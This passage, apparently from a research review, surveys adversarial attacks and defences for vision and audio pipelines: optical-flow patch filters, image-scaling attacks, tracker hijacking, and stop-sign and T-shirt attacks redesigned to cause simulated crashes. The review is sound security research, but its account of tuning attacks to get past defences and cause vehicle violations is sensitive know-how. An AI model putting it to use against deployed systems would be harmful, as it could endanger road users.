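| RAFT | 0.63 → 0.80 | 1.42 → 0.94 | 1.36 → 0.68 |
| GMA | 0.61 → 0.91 | 1.55 → 0.90 | 1.39 → 0.70 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 → 0.78 | 1.42 → 0.83 | 1.30 → 0.68 |

ILP lowers the attacked error on five of the seven networks, including RAFT, but this doesn't show that it helps them, because an attacker doesn't have to use a patch that improves the flow. With no patch, ILP-defended RAFT already has an error of 1.36 pixels, compared with 0.80 for undefended RAFT under the vanilla patch. If each version of a network is judged by the higher of its attacked and unattacked errors, both filters make every network except FlowNetC worse, though by less than half a pixel on SpyNet, PWC-Net and FlowNetCRobust.

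These errors under attack are probably lower than the worst case. Scheurer and colleagues trained the patches to reverse the estimator's own flow, but an attacker trying to maximise the error against the true flow would choose a different loss.

Their practical conclusion about KITTI therefore still holds when the reference changes, but their statement that the filters "harm the robustness" of accurate networks needs qualifying. On RAFT, the matching patches changed the flow a lot but did not make it less accurate. The filter itself reduced the accuracy, including on clean frames.

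### Settings, attacks and network versions

Scheurer and colleagues tuned the filters on FlowNetC alone and chose more aggressive settings than the published ones. For LGS, they raised the multiplier on the rescaled gradient from 2.3 to 15, which lowered the gradient above which a marked pixel goes completely black from about 0.43 to about 0.067. For ILP, they lowered the block threshold from 0.25 to 0.15 and the cut-off for individual pixels from 0.05 to about 0.033, so the filter repaints more of the frame.

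Gentler filter settings might have done less damage to RAFT's clean flow, but they could hardly have made the filter worthwhile against these patches, which shifted undefended RAFT's flow by only 0.33 pixels. The choice of settings therefore casts more doubt on the size of the harm than on the conclusion.

The patch designed for a given filter also wasn't always the most harmful to networks using that filter. It was the strongest of the three patches in nine of the 14 combinations of network and filter. For example, the output of ILP-defended FlowNetCRobust moved by 3.25 pixels under the ILP-aware patch but by 4.21 under the LGS-aware one. Stronger attacks would raise the defended networks' scores further, so the weakness of these attacks makes the filters look better than they are and can't explain why they did badly.

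The result may depend on which version of RAFT was tested. On KITTI 2015, Scheurer and colleagues report a clean error of 0.63 pixels, while *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* reports 5.86. The two teams evidently used differently trained networks, and the lower error suggests that Scheurer and colleagues used one fine-tuned on KITTI scenes. Such a network might be unusually accurate on clean KITTI frames but also more sensitive than usual to a filter that alters them. Neither team tested this, but results on other datasets give some idea of how far the finding extends.

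### Other datasets

Scheurer and colleagues repeated the tests on four more datasets, training new patches for each. HD1K contains real driving video. Spring, Sintel and Driving are computer-rendered, and Spring is the most recent and detailed. Sintel and Driving each come in a "clean" and a "final" version, which differ in how the scenes were rendered.

The table shows RAFT's results, in pixels. The robustness values again use the vanilla patch without a defence and the matching patch with one.

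| Dataset | Quality: none / LGS / ILP | Robustness value: none / LGS / ILP |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.63 / 1.42 / 1.36 | 0.33 / 1.46 / 1.49 |
| HD1K | 0.46 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Spring | 0.29 / 0.66 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.41 / 0.15 |
| Sintel, clean | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.19 / 0.14 / 0.14 |
| Sintel, final | 1.49 / 1.56 / 1.52 | 0.43 / 0.33 / 0.20 |
| Driving, clean | 37.32 / 36.63 / 36.75 | 2.85 / 3.72 / 3.27 |
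| Driving, final | 40.87 / 41.96 / 41.60 | 4.74 / 5.44 / 3.28 |

The filters worsened both of RAFT's scores on KITTI, HD1K and Spring, although the changes on HD1K were around a tenth of a pixel or less. The pattern reversed on Sintel, where ILP more than halved RAFT's robustness value on the final version and added only 0.03 pixels to its clean error.

On the final version of Sintel, both filters improved the robustness value of RAFT and five of the other six networks under the matching attack, and only SpyNet got worse. With ILP, GMA's value fell from 4.72 to 0.20, while its clean error rose from 1.45 to 1.47. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that any improvements are small and limited to a few networks, which understates their results on Sintel.

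They attribute the difference to the images. In Sintel and Driving, sharp gradients become steadily rarer as they get stronger, while KITTI, HD1K and Spring don't show such a regular pattern. Natural scenes may therefore contain more harmless detail that the filters treat as a patch. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing datasets, and no experiment varied only the texture of a scene.

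At least one of the extra results also looks unreliable. On the clean version of Driving, the vanilla patch changed undefended FlowNetC's output by 3.64 pixels, while the ILP-aware patch changed it by 5.34. The vanilla patch should have been at least as harmful, because it had no filter to evade. On the final version, it changed the same network's output by 93.15 pixels. The vanilla attack on the clean version probably failed to train properly.

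The evidence against using these filters with accurate networks is fairly strong for real driving video. On rendered scenes like Sintel's, ILP sometimes made the networks a good deal more robust while reducing clean accuracy only slightly. None of the datasets contains the sports and household clips used in action recognition, so it is unknown how much damage the filters do on those clips.

### Repairing the network instead

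*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* looked for what makes FlowNetC vulnerable to patches and then removed it. Ranjan and colleagues had suspected FlowNetC's encoder-decoder design, but FlowNetS, a sibling network with the same general design, proved fairly robust. The main difference is that FlowNetC contains a correlation layer, which compares features from the two frames to find where each part of the picture went.

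Each feature entering FlowNetC's correlation layer summarises an area of only 31 by 31 pixels. If a patch with a repeating pattern fills this area, many positions in the second frame match equally well. This is a form of the aperture problem, in which a small window onto a repetitive pattern shows too little to determine its motion. Later layers spread the ambiguous signal across the image.

The researchers checked this by replacing parts of FlowNetC's internal activity during an attack with activity recorded when the patch was harmless noise. Replacing the output of the correlation layer cut the error from 25.95 to 12.67 pixels. Replacing the output of a route that bypasses this layer raised the error slightly, to 28.36 pixels. The attack therefore depended on the correlation layer.

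They then made FlowNetCRobust by adding layers to FlowNetC before the correlation layer and training it with RAFT's procedure. The added layers widened the image area that each feature depends on to 103 by 103 pixels. They also made the reverse change to RAFT, giving it FlowNetC's early layers and removing a separate part that supplies context. To attack all these networks, they drew a patch of black and white stripes by hand and tried it at many positions in each frame.

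| Network | Clean error | Error at a typical position | Error at the worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 9.95 | 9.60 | 13.08 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| RAFT with FlowNetC's early layers and no context part | 6.33 | 7.03 | 19.12 |

These errors are measured against the true flow, for a patch 102 pixels wide. Redesigning FlowNetC made it robust, and the reverse change made RAFT more fragile. Together, these results are much better evidence of a cause than a comparison between unrelated networks. Gradient masking can't explain the improvement because the striped patch can be made without gradients. Some of FlowNetCRobust's gain may come from its new training procedure, but versions with a larger receptive field before the correlation layer were generally more robust.

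However, a repeating pattern alone isn't enough to fool FlowNetC. Scheurer and colleagues' checkerboard raised the network's error only from 15.42 to 16.21 pixels, so the pattern's form or spacing must matter too.

Scheurer and colleagues' scores confirm that the redesign improved both quality and robustness, while adding a filter to FlowNetCRobust made both worse. The redesign addresses only patch attacks. The same researchers showed that an attacker with the network's weights and the input frames can make flow networks produce almost any chosen flow by adding faint noise to the whole picture.

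### Detecting a patch without changing the picture

Kim, Cintas and colleagues describe SADL, the patch detector mentioned earlier, in *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space of Optical Flow Networks*. SADL does not change the frames, so an ordinary video that triggers no alarm produces the same flow as it would without the detector.

SADL first records the activity of each unit in one of the flow network's inner layers on clean images. For a new pair of frames, it calculates how unusual each unit's activity is:

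$$p_j = \frac{\#\{\text{clean images with activity at least as high}\} + 1}{M + 1}$$

where M is the number of clean images. If M is 99 and only one clean image produced activity as high as the new one, then p = 2/100 = 0.02. On clean frames, about 5% of units should have a p-value below 0.05. If 40 out of 100 units in a small region do, something in that region is probably abnormal.

The method searches for the region and the set of feature channels with the most abnormal p-values. It searches only small square regions, because a patch occupies one place while random false alarms tend to be scattered. The position of the most abnormal region indicates where the patch is in the frame.

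With patches covering 4.8% of the frame, SADL detected and located attacks on RAFT with an average precision of 0.946 on KITTI and 0.951 on Sintel. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks attacked inputs above clean ones, and a perfect score is 1. It doesn't measure how many false alarms a driver would get in a week, which depends on the alarm threshold and how rare attacks are.

Kim and colleagues generated the patches with the method of Ranjan and colleagues, which contains no term for evading a detector, so the results don't show how SADL would perform against an attacker who also tried to keep the network's internal activity normal. Kim and colleagues also leave repairing the flow to future work, so SADL can't yet replace a filter. A system might stop relying on the flow when SADL detects a patch, but it would then need another source of information about motion.

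### More recent work on flow robustness

Later research mostly addresses other threats and doesn't reverse the finding about LGS and ILP. Oei and colleagues' benchmark, for example, tests networks against noise, blur and bad weather, so a good score is not evidence that a network resists a patch optimised against it.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* tests a defence directly on optical flow. It shifts the frames by a few pixels in different directions, runs RAFT's feature extractor on each shifted copy, shifts the features back and averages them. The useful features should line up, while the effects of the attack should partly cancel. When the attack added faint noise to the whole frame, the defence recovered up to 29.2% of the accuracy RAFT had lost, measured by end-point error (EPE).

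Averaging features avoids the blacked-out areas that made LGS so harmful, but an attack spread over the whole frame is quite different from a patch. In the paper's tests on small photographs, the defended classifier's accuracy fell from 55.17% to 52.39% when the attacker knew every shift, still above the original classifier's 46.37%. That is encouraging for classification, but it doesn't establish how well the defended flow estimator would withstand such an attacker.

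*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* describes an attack that replaces the printed patch with adversarial patterns displayed in a real scene using infrared light, which change as the video runs. In Scheurer and colleagues' tests, RAFT did well partly because it correctly identified the patch as stationary. A changing pattern may be harder to identify this way, so RAFT's low robustness value against a pasted patch may not carry over to the infrared attack.

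## Which attacks should a component face, and when do results for parts add up to a result for the whole?

Scheurer and colleagues could choose an attack easily because the flow estimator is the first model in the pipeline. Anyone who can put a patch in front of the camera can put it in the estimator's input. The action classifier comes later and receives only flow fields that the estimator has produced, so a team that tests it alone has to decide which flow fields the attack may use.

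### Two threat models for a stage in the middle

In a *direct attack*, the attacker changes the component's own input in any way that a budget allows. In an attack *through the pipeline*, the attacker changes only the video, and the component receives whatever the upstream stage makes of it. For a classifier H behind an estimator G, the two sets of possible inputs are

$$B = \{u : d(u, G(x)) \le r\} \qquad\qquad A = \{G(x+\delta) : \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon\}$$

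where d is a distance between flow fields, r is the budget for changing the flow and ε is the budget for changing the frames.

Suppose two neighbouring points on a walker's arm both move 3 pixels per frame. A direct attacker may change each speed by up to 0.6 pixels. The estimator smooths its output, so neighbouring speeds never differ by more than 0.5, but an attacker who alters the frames can push both of them up to about 9. Two simple classifiers then give opposite results:

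| Classifier's rule | Direct attack | Attack through the frames |
|---|---|---|
| "Waving" if the speeds differ by more than 1 | (3.6, 2.4): wrong label | (9, 8.5): right label |
| "Running" if the average speed exceeds 5 | (3.6, 3.6): right label | (9, 8.5): wrong label |

The direct test overstates the danger to the first classifier because this estimator can't produce the harmful flow field. It understates the danger to the second because the estimator magnifies a small change in the frames into a large change in the flow.

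Attacking through the frames gives the right answer for both classifiers, but only with this estimator. If the team later installs a sharper estimator that lets neighbouring speeds differ by 1.5, the first classifier may fail even though it is unchanged. Testing the classifier directly with a large budget is more pessimistic, but the result is still valid after the upgrade.

The choice of attacks also depends on which part of the pipeline the attacker can access. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) considers it more realistic for an attacker to alter the input to the preprocessing stage, for example by compromising the camera, than to alter the classifier's input directly.

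### Attacks at different stages of an audio pipeline

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari et al., 2021) studies systems that identify a speaker by voice, which some banks use to authenticate customers. The paper numbers the stages at which an attacker might add a perturbation: the analogue sound wave (4), the digital recording (3), the features computed from it (2), the model's input (1) and the final classification layer (0). In one of the pipelines studied, the model's input is a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment.

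Attacks on the spectrogram itself left a trace. A Fourier transform turns a recording into frequencies, and because sound samples are real numbers, the sizes of the values after the first read the same forwards and backwards. For the samples 1, 2, 3, 4, the sizes are 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. If an attacker changes only the last size to 3, it no longer matches the second, so no recording could have produced the result.

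The speaker model that Travers and colleagues tested receives both halves of the spectrogram. Standard gradient attacks on the spectrogram broke the symmetry between the halves, while attacks on the recording preserved it automatically. A one-line symmetry check caught all the standard spectrogram attacks. An attacker who knows about the check can get round it, but needs a larger perturbation and more computation.

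Attacks on the spectrogram are still relevant in some systems, where the customer's phone computes the spectrogram and a server runs the model. A malicious phone app could then send the server any spectrogram, so the direct attack would be the realistic one.

Travers and colleagues also tested an attack that confines its noise to between 7 and 8 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive. Practical recording equipment strongly weakens sound in this band. When 150 attacked recordings went straight to the pipeline, accuracy fell to 31.3%. With a filter that removed frequencies above 7 kHz, it fell only to 79.3%, and with a stricter 6.5 kHz filter, to 92%. This attack is therefore less of a threat than the unfiltered result suggests. But it was not designed to get past the filter. An attacker who accounted for the filter could move the noise to lower frequencies, where it would survive but be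 easier to hear.

They then built a white-box attack that tries to fool the model while keeping the change to the spectrogram small. To bring accuracy down to 40%, it needed half as much change to the spectrogram as an attack that ignored the spectrogram, but about 1.25 times as much change to the recording. Travers and colleagues argue that studying models in isolation made audio systems look more vulnerable than they are. That is fair for the attacks that the filter or symmetry check stopped, but their own attack still worked through the whole pipeline.

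### Resizing, cropping and compression

Most image classifiers accept only one image size, so the surrounding system first crops or shrinks each image, and often compresses it too. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how these steps affect an attacker who can submit images but see only the predicted labels. The table gives the average size of the change that HopSkipJump, an attack of this kind, needed to make to an image to fool a standard classifier. A larger number means the system was harder to fool.

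| Upstream step | Attack ignores the step | Attack accounts for the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels across | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping the nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

This shrinking method keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. If the attacker spreads noise evenly over the large image, the noise's total size, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is 1,024/224 = 4.57 times that of the part that survives. The measured ratio is 16.5/3.6 = 4.58, so nearly all of the apparent robustness came from noise that the attacker wasted on discarded pixels.

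The better attack works on the small image and then calculates the smallest change to the large image that produces that small image when shrunk. JPEG compression needs a different method because it rounds values, so many inputs give the same output. The attack therefore compresses each trial image before submitting it, so that each query tests only changes that survive compression.

An attacker can also discover the upstream steps from the labels alone. Sitawarin and colleagues' method first finds two almost identical images that get different labels, so that nearly any disturbance changes at least one label. It then makes changes to both images that the suspected preprocessing step would erase. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the pipeline probably uses that step. On models hosted by Hugging Face, identifying a common resizing step took about 49 queries on average.

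In this test, JPEG compression made the classifier easier to fool with the informed attack, which needed a change of 1.5 with compression and 3.6 without it. But QEBA, which tries to force a particular wrong label, needed a larger change with compression (21.0) than without it (19.1).

Sitawarin and colleagues say their attacks are as effective as attacks on the classifier alone. Their results support this for cropping and simple shrinking, but not for neural compression or several steps in a row. When the system resized, cropped and then JPEG-compressed each image, informed QEBA needed a change of 153.7. The combination may offer real protection, or the attack may handle it poorly.

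*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) observes that routine preprocessing, especially compression, can make adversarial examples much less effective. The JPEG figures above are a reason to ask whether the attacker accounted for the compression.

### When the upstream stage helps the attacker

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, found that shrinking images before classifying them can make a system more vulnerable. They attacked a classifier that takes images 224 pixels across, first alone and then behind a scaler that receives images 672 pixels across. With 10,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded 33% of the time on the classifier alone and only slightly more often, 36%, on the whole pipeline. When they steered the noise towards changes that the scaler preserves, the success rate on the pipeline rose to 74%.

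This seems to conflict with Sitawarin and colleagues' results, where the informed attack did only about as well as an attack on the classifier alone, but the two papers measure the size of the change differently. Gao and colleagues divide it by the scaling ratio, because the same total change is harder to see in a larger picture. On that measure, the 3.7 in the table becomes 3.7/4.57 = 0.81, compared with 3.6 for the classifier alone. Whether the scaler helps the attacker therefore depends on how the evaluator sets the attack budget.

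The scaler also allows an attack that doesn't need a weakness in the classifier. *Adversarial Preprocessing* traces it to how scaling algorithms combine downsampling with convolution, which gives some pixels far more weight than others. By changing only the heavily weighted pixels, an attacker can make a picture of a dog shrink into a picture of a cat. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack would work even if the neural network were robust to adversarial examples. The classifier receives an ordinary picture of a cat and labels it correctly, so testing the classifier alone can't reveal the problem.

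Developers responded with defences for the scaler. One replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood before shrinking the image, which makes it hard to hide a whole second picture. Gao and colleagues found that faint noise could still get through, because it needs to move each median only slightly. With the median filter on, their attack succeeded on 39.2% of images, compared with 33% for the classifier alone. Without a gradient estimate designed for the median, the attack succeeded on only 19%, which would have made the filter look useful.

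Four of the five scaling defences tested could be bypassed. The exception was a filter that picks a random pixel from each neighbourhood, which also held up when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. All five defences had been effective against the attack that hides a second picture, so testing the scaler against that attack alone would have missed the weakness in the other four.

The problem also exists in commercial systems. In a test of Tencent's image analysis service with 100 images and 3,000 queries per image, exploiting the scaler raised the attack's success rate from 21.8% to 51.7%.

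### When bounds on the parts give a bound on the whole

Separate results can be combined if every flow field the attacker can produce lies inside a set on which the classifier's label is known to stay the same. In the earlier notation, A has to lie inside B. Let e be the furthest that any attack within the budget can move the estimator's output on a given video:

$$e = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} d\big(G(x+\delta),\, G(x)\big)$$

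Suppose H gives the same label to every flow field within a distance r of the clean one, G(x). If e ≤ r, every attacked flow field lies within that distance, so

$$H(G(x+\delta)) = H(G(x)) \quad \text{for every } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

For example, suppose a classifier answers "running" when the average speed over all pixels exceeds 3 pixels per frame, and the average in a clean clip is 4.2. If d is the EPE, an attack that moves the flow by e can lower the average speed by at most e, because the length of a vector can't change by more than the vector itself does. So the label can't change if e is below 1.2. If someone proves that no attack within the budget can move the flow by more than 0.9 pixels, the average stays at 3.3 or above, and the pipeline is robust on this clip. If the best available bound is 1.5, the pipeline may or may not be robust on this clip.

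The guarantee is only that the label won't change. If the classifier mislabels the clean clip, it will go on mislabelling the attacked one.

Scheurer and colleagues' robustness values can't be used as e. They measure the damage from the attacks the team found, and a better attack might do more. They are also averages over many frame pairs, and they exclude the patch's own area, which a downstream classifier would still receive.

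Even a proven bound is often too loose to be useful. As in the goalkeeper example, the attack that moves the flow furthest may not be the one that threatens the label. Suppose an attacker can shift the flow by 2 pixels in the background but only 0.3 on the person, while the classifier can tolerate errors of 3 pixels in the background and 0.5 on the person at the same time. The pipeline is robust. But if we give each stage a single number for the largest shift anywhere, the estimator's is 2 and the classifier's is 0.5, so we can't use the rule to show that the pipeline is robust. In this case, separate numbers for the person and the background would be enough to show it.

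Using different units for different components causes further losses. A team might measure the estimator's error by EPE but certify the classifier by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. For a flow field of 224 by 224 pixels, an EPE of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 norm of 22.4 if the error is spread evenly, but about 5,018 if it all falls on one pixel. Unless the team knows how the error is distributed, it has to assume the larger figure.

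Slack in the bounds also multiplies along a chain. If each of three stages has a bound on how much it can magnify a change, and each bound is twice as large as it needs to be, the bound for the whole pipeline is eight times too large.

### Why average errors don't combine in the same way

EPE averages over the pixels of one flow field, which is fine as long as the limit holds for every attack on that video. Averaging over different videos loses the information needed to combine the results. In this example, two classifiers have the same average tolerance, in pixels of EPE:

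| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift the attacker can cause | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Shift that classifier P tolerates | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Shift that classifier Q tolerates | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

P is safe on both clips, but Q has no guarantee on clip 2, where the attacker can move the flow by 1.8 pixels and Q tolerates only 1. The averages can't distinguish the two cases because they don't show whether the clips with the most fragile flow also have the most fragile labels.

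An average can still give a weak guarantee if the classifier has the same tolerance r on every clip. If the largest possible shifts average m pixels, then by Markov's inequality they exceed r on at most a fraction m/r of the clips. With an average of 0.9 pixels, at least 70% of the labels are safe if the tolerance is 3 pixels, but only 10% are guaranteed safe if it is 1 pixel.

### Certifying a pipeline with a logical stage

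*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applied the composition rule to two-stage systems. In the first stage, several neural networks, called sensors, each give the probability that a statement about the input is true. The second stage combines these probabilities with logical rules, such as "every gorilla is a great ape". If an attack makes one sensor report a siamang, which is a lesser ape, while another still reports a great ape, the conflict lowers the probability of the false answer.

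They first bound how far an attack on the image can move each sensor's probability, and then how far such movements can shift the final answer. For the first step they used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many copies of the image with added random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the smoothed probability is p, an attack with an L2 norm of at most C leaves a probability p′ with

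$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - C/\sigma\big) \;\le\; p' \;\le\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + C/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 0.9 and C equals σ, the probability can't fall below 0.61, so a yes-or-no answer stays the same. If C is 2σ, the lower limit is 0.24 and the guarantee is gone.

The second step is harder. Yang and colleagues proved that checking the robustness of the logical stage is, in general, at least as hard as computing its probabilities, which is intractable for large sets of rules. They therefore assume a system small enough to compute exactly. Its output is a ratio of two sums, and their method bounds each sum separately, as if the attacker could choose a different perturbation for each. This loosens the final bound further, though adjustable terms tighten it somewhat.

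The method was tested on images of 18 primate species, with 25 sensors for the species and their groups. The table gives the percentage of predictions certified as both correct and stable, with σ = 0.25.

| Share of sensors attacked | Attack size 0.25: with rules / without | Attack size 0.5: with rules / without |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0 / 53.1 | 76.2 / 20.2 |
| 20% | 76.1 / 53.0 | 59.9 / 20.2 |
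| 50% | 60.3 / 52.4 | 34.2 / 20.0 |

The rules help most when the attacker reaches only a few sensors, but that may be the less realistic case. All 25 sensors classify the same picture, so an attacker who alters the picture before it reaches them changes every sensor's input. Attacking only 10% of the sensors would require separate access to their inputs. The primate results stop at 50% of sensors attacked, where the rules' advantage has shrunk to 8 points for the smaller attack.

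The results also show that a stable label isn't enough, because it can be wrong. With 10% of the sensors under the smaller attack, 95.0% of predictions were certifiably stable but only 85.0% were also correct, so 10% of predictions were guaranteed to stay wrong.

In a second experiment, the sensors extracted share prices from news articles, and Yang and colleagues did attack all of them. When they lowered each sensor's confidence in its top answer by 0.5, they could certify 100% of the answers with the rules and 94.7% without. When they lowered it by 0.9, the figures were 58.8% and 38.4%. They attacked the logical stage directly, by altering the sensors' outputs rather than the articles. The experiment therefore measures how much sensor error the rules can tolerate, but not how much error an attacker could cause by rewriting an article.

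### Attacking the main model or the whole pipeline

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar system for road signs. A main network classifies the sign, and weaker auxiliary models check features such as its shape. Stop signs are octagonal, so a sign classified as a stop sign but detected as rectangular is suspicious.

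They also proved how much the auxiliary models can help under certain assumptions. In the simplest case, the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. Half of the auxiliary models look for evidence that is enough to identify the sign, and the other half for features that the sign must have. With n models of each type, each supporting the right answer with probability t when its rule applies and misfiring with probability f otherwise, the system's accuracy is at least

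$$1 - \exp\big(-2n(t-f)^2\big)$$

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, this gives 86% for four models of each type and 99% for ten. But the proof assumes that, for a given true answer, the models make their mistakes independently. An attacker who knows about all of them can look for one change that fools several at once, and the formula then no longer applies.

In the experiments, physical attacks on stop signs reduced the main network's accuracy from 100% to 5%. The full pipeline scored 87.5% on the attacked signs and still 100% on clean ones. The scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of about 40 signs, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

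However, these white-box attacks targeted only the main network, not the auxiliary models, so the 87.5% is a result against a vanilla attack.

Gürel and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, in which they trained a substitute network to imitate either the main network or the whole pipeline and then attacked the substitute. They report large gains in robustness against these attacks too. Imitating the whole pipeline takes the auxiliary models into account, but the substitute may miss weaknesses particular to the stages it imitates. Such weaknesses can matter a great deal, since Gao and colleagues' attack on a full pipeline was twice as successful once it used the scaler.

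## When does testing the component alone give the wrong answer?

A component's error, such as a wrong flow vector or a missed detection, causes harm only through what the whole system then does, such as driving through a stop sign or delivering an infected file. Testing the component alone can overstate the risk if later stages correct the error before it has any effect, or understate the risk if they turn a small error into a large one. Developers who take this view start with the harm they want to prevent and test components only where doing so helps to explain that harm.

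Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, argue from experience that testing a component alone can give the wrong answer. They had full access to machine learning systems with millions of users and looked for ways to break them. The vulnerabilities were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. In one case, a model failed to stop invalid inputs, so later models received data outside the range they could handle.

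For example, a door might open if one model accepts that the camera is seeing a live person and another recognises an employee's face. If the code treats a crash of the first model as acceptance, an attacker needs only a way to crash it and a photograph of an employee, even if both models could score perfectly on their own tests. Evtimov and colleagues therefore want threat models, which describe who might attack and how, to cover the interactions between stages and how one failure leads to others.

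The surrounding system can also protect a weak model. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the software. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs may therefore be hard to attack, but a test of the model alone would leave out this protection. Their paper gives no measurements for these findings, but studies of driving software provide some.

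### Errors that a tracker absorbs

Driving software rarely acts on a single video frame. An object detector draws a box around each car or sign, and a tracker links each object's boxes across successive frames into a path. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied attacks on both stages together. Their tracker registers a new object only after the detector has found it in H frames, and drops a known object only after R frames without it. At 30 frames per second, the recommended settings are H = 6 and R = 60.

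To make the tracker lose a car by erasing it, an attacker has to fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98%, or 59 frames in 60. Even this is too low if the frames are independent, because the chance of 60 straight successes is then (59/60)⁶⁰, or about 36%. The best road test they cite had a success rate of 72%. In their own tests, erasing the car for fewer than 60 frames fooled the tracker at most about 25% of the time.

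They then designed an attack for the tracker, which erases the car's box and creates a false one slightly to the side. Suppose the real box is 60 pixels wide and centred at position 100, and the car isn't moving sideways. The attack puts a false box at 80 for one frame. The boxes' shared area divided by the total area they cover is 40/80 = 0.5, so the tracker links the false box to the car. If the tracker relies fully on the new box, it calculates a sideways speed of 20 pixels per frame and predicts that the car will be at 60 in the next frame.

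The attack is now over, and the detector correctly finds the car at 100, but the overlap with the expected position is only 20/100 = 0.2. If the tracker needs an overlap of at least 0.3 to link the two, it treats the real car as a new object and ignores it until the detector has found it six times. Meanwhile, the false path can continue for up to two seconds.

This attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time when it altered three frames. Three frames are only 5% of a two-second stretch of video, so the detector would score well on a test that counted wrong frames. It would score terribly on the same test against a patch that erased the car from 50 frames in a row, even though the tracker would usually withstand that patch.

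Jia and colleagues used 20 clips, chosen by hand from 100 random ones, and altered the video digitally. They counted an attack as successful when the tracker lost the car, so they didn't measure whether a vehicle would crash.

### Stop signs and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how detection errors affect a vehicle's driving. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance bands, they measured how often a detector missed the sign. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controls, and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

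The attacks made four detectors miss the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the distance bands. But at speeds where the car stopped for an ordinary sign, the attacks never made it cross the line.

The 71.2% average success rate overstates the attack's effect. It comes from YOLO v2, an old detector that couldn't find even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and it counts the misses at those distances as successes for the attack. An ordinary sign would score 66.4% on the same measure. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. In this case the component test was poor, and the attack added little error for the later stages to correct.

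Distance matters because a car has to detect the sign while it still has room to stop. Its braking distance is v²/2a for speed v and deceleration a, which is 15 metres at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a deceleration of 6 m/s². An attack that works only within that distance comes too late, and one that works only at long range fails if the tracker picks up the sign before the car has to brake.

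Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the critical distances, which lie between the braking distance and the distance at which the detector first finds the sign. They also matched the sign sizes used in training to how the sign would appear to a camera during an approach. At constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at size s is proportional to 1/s², so about four times as many frames show it 30 pixels wide as 60 pixels wide.

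| Attack and detector | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical distances | Violations at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% / – / – |
| RP2 on YOLO v2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% / – / – |
| FTE on YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% / 0% / – |
| FTE on YOLO v3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% / 100% / – |
| FTE on YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
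| FTE on YOLO v5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

RP2 and FTE are published attacks. A dash marks speeds left out because the car didn't reliably stop even for an ordinary sign. The 10% comes from a version with one further change to the attack. Each violation figure is based on ten runs.

The average over all distances ranks two of the attacks in the wrong order. The original RP2 attack scored 71.2% and caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 scored 62.3% and caused violations in every run at 35 mph. The average over critical distances ranks them correctly. It still measures the detector alone, but a tester needs to know the car's speed and brakes to choose those distances.

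The simulation may also have made the original attacks look weaker than they are. It deleted each detection independently, whereas real misses may come in runs. Suppose a tracker drops a sign after six missed frames in a row, and the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames. If the misses are independent, any given six consecutive frames will all be misses only about 5% of the time. If the same misses came in long runs, the tracker would lose the sign much more often.

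Some attacks still succeeded despite the pipeline's later stages. When Wang and colleagues tested an existing patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. Their redesign raised the collision rate to about 82%.

### Lane detection and steering

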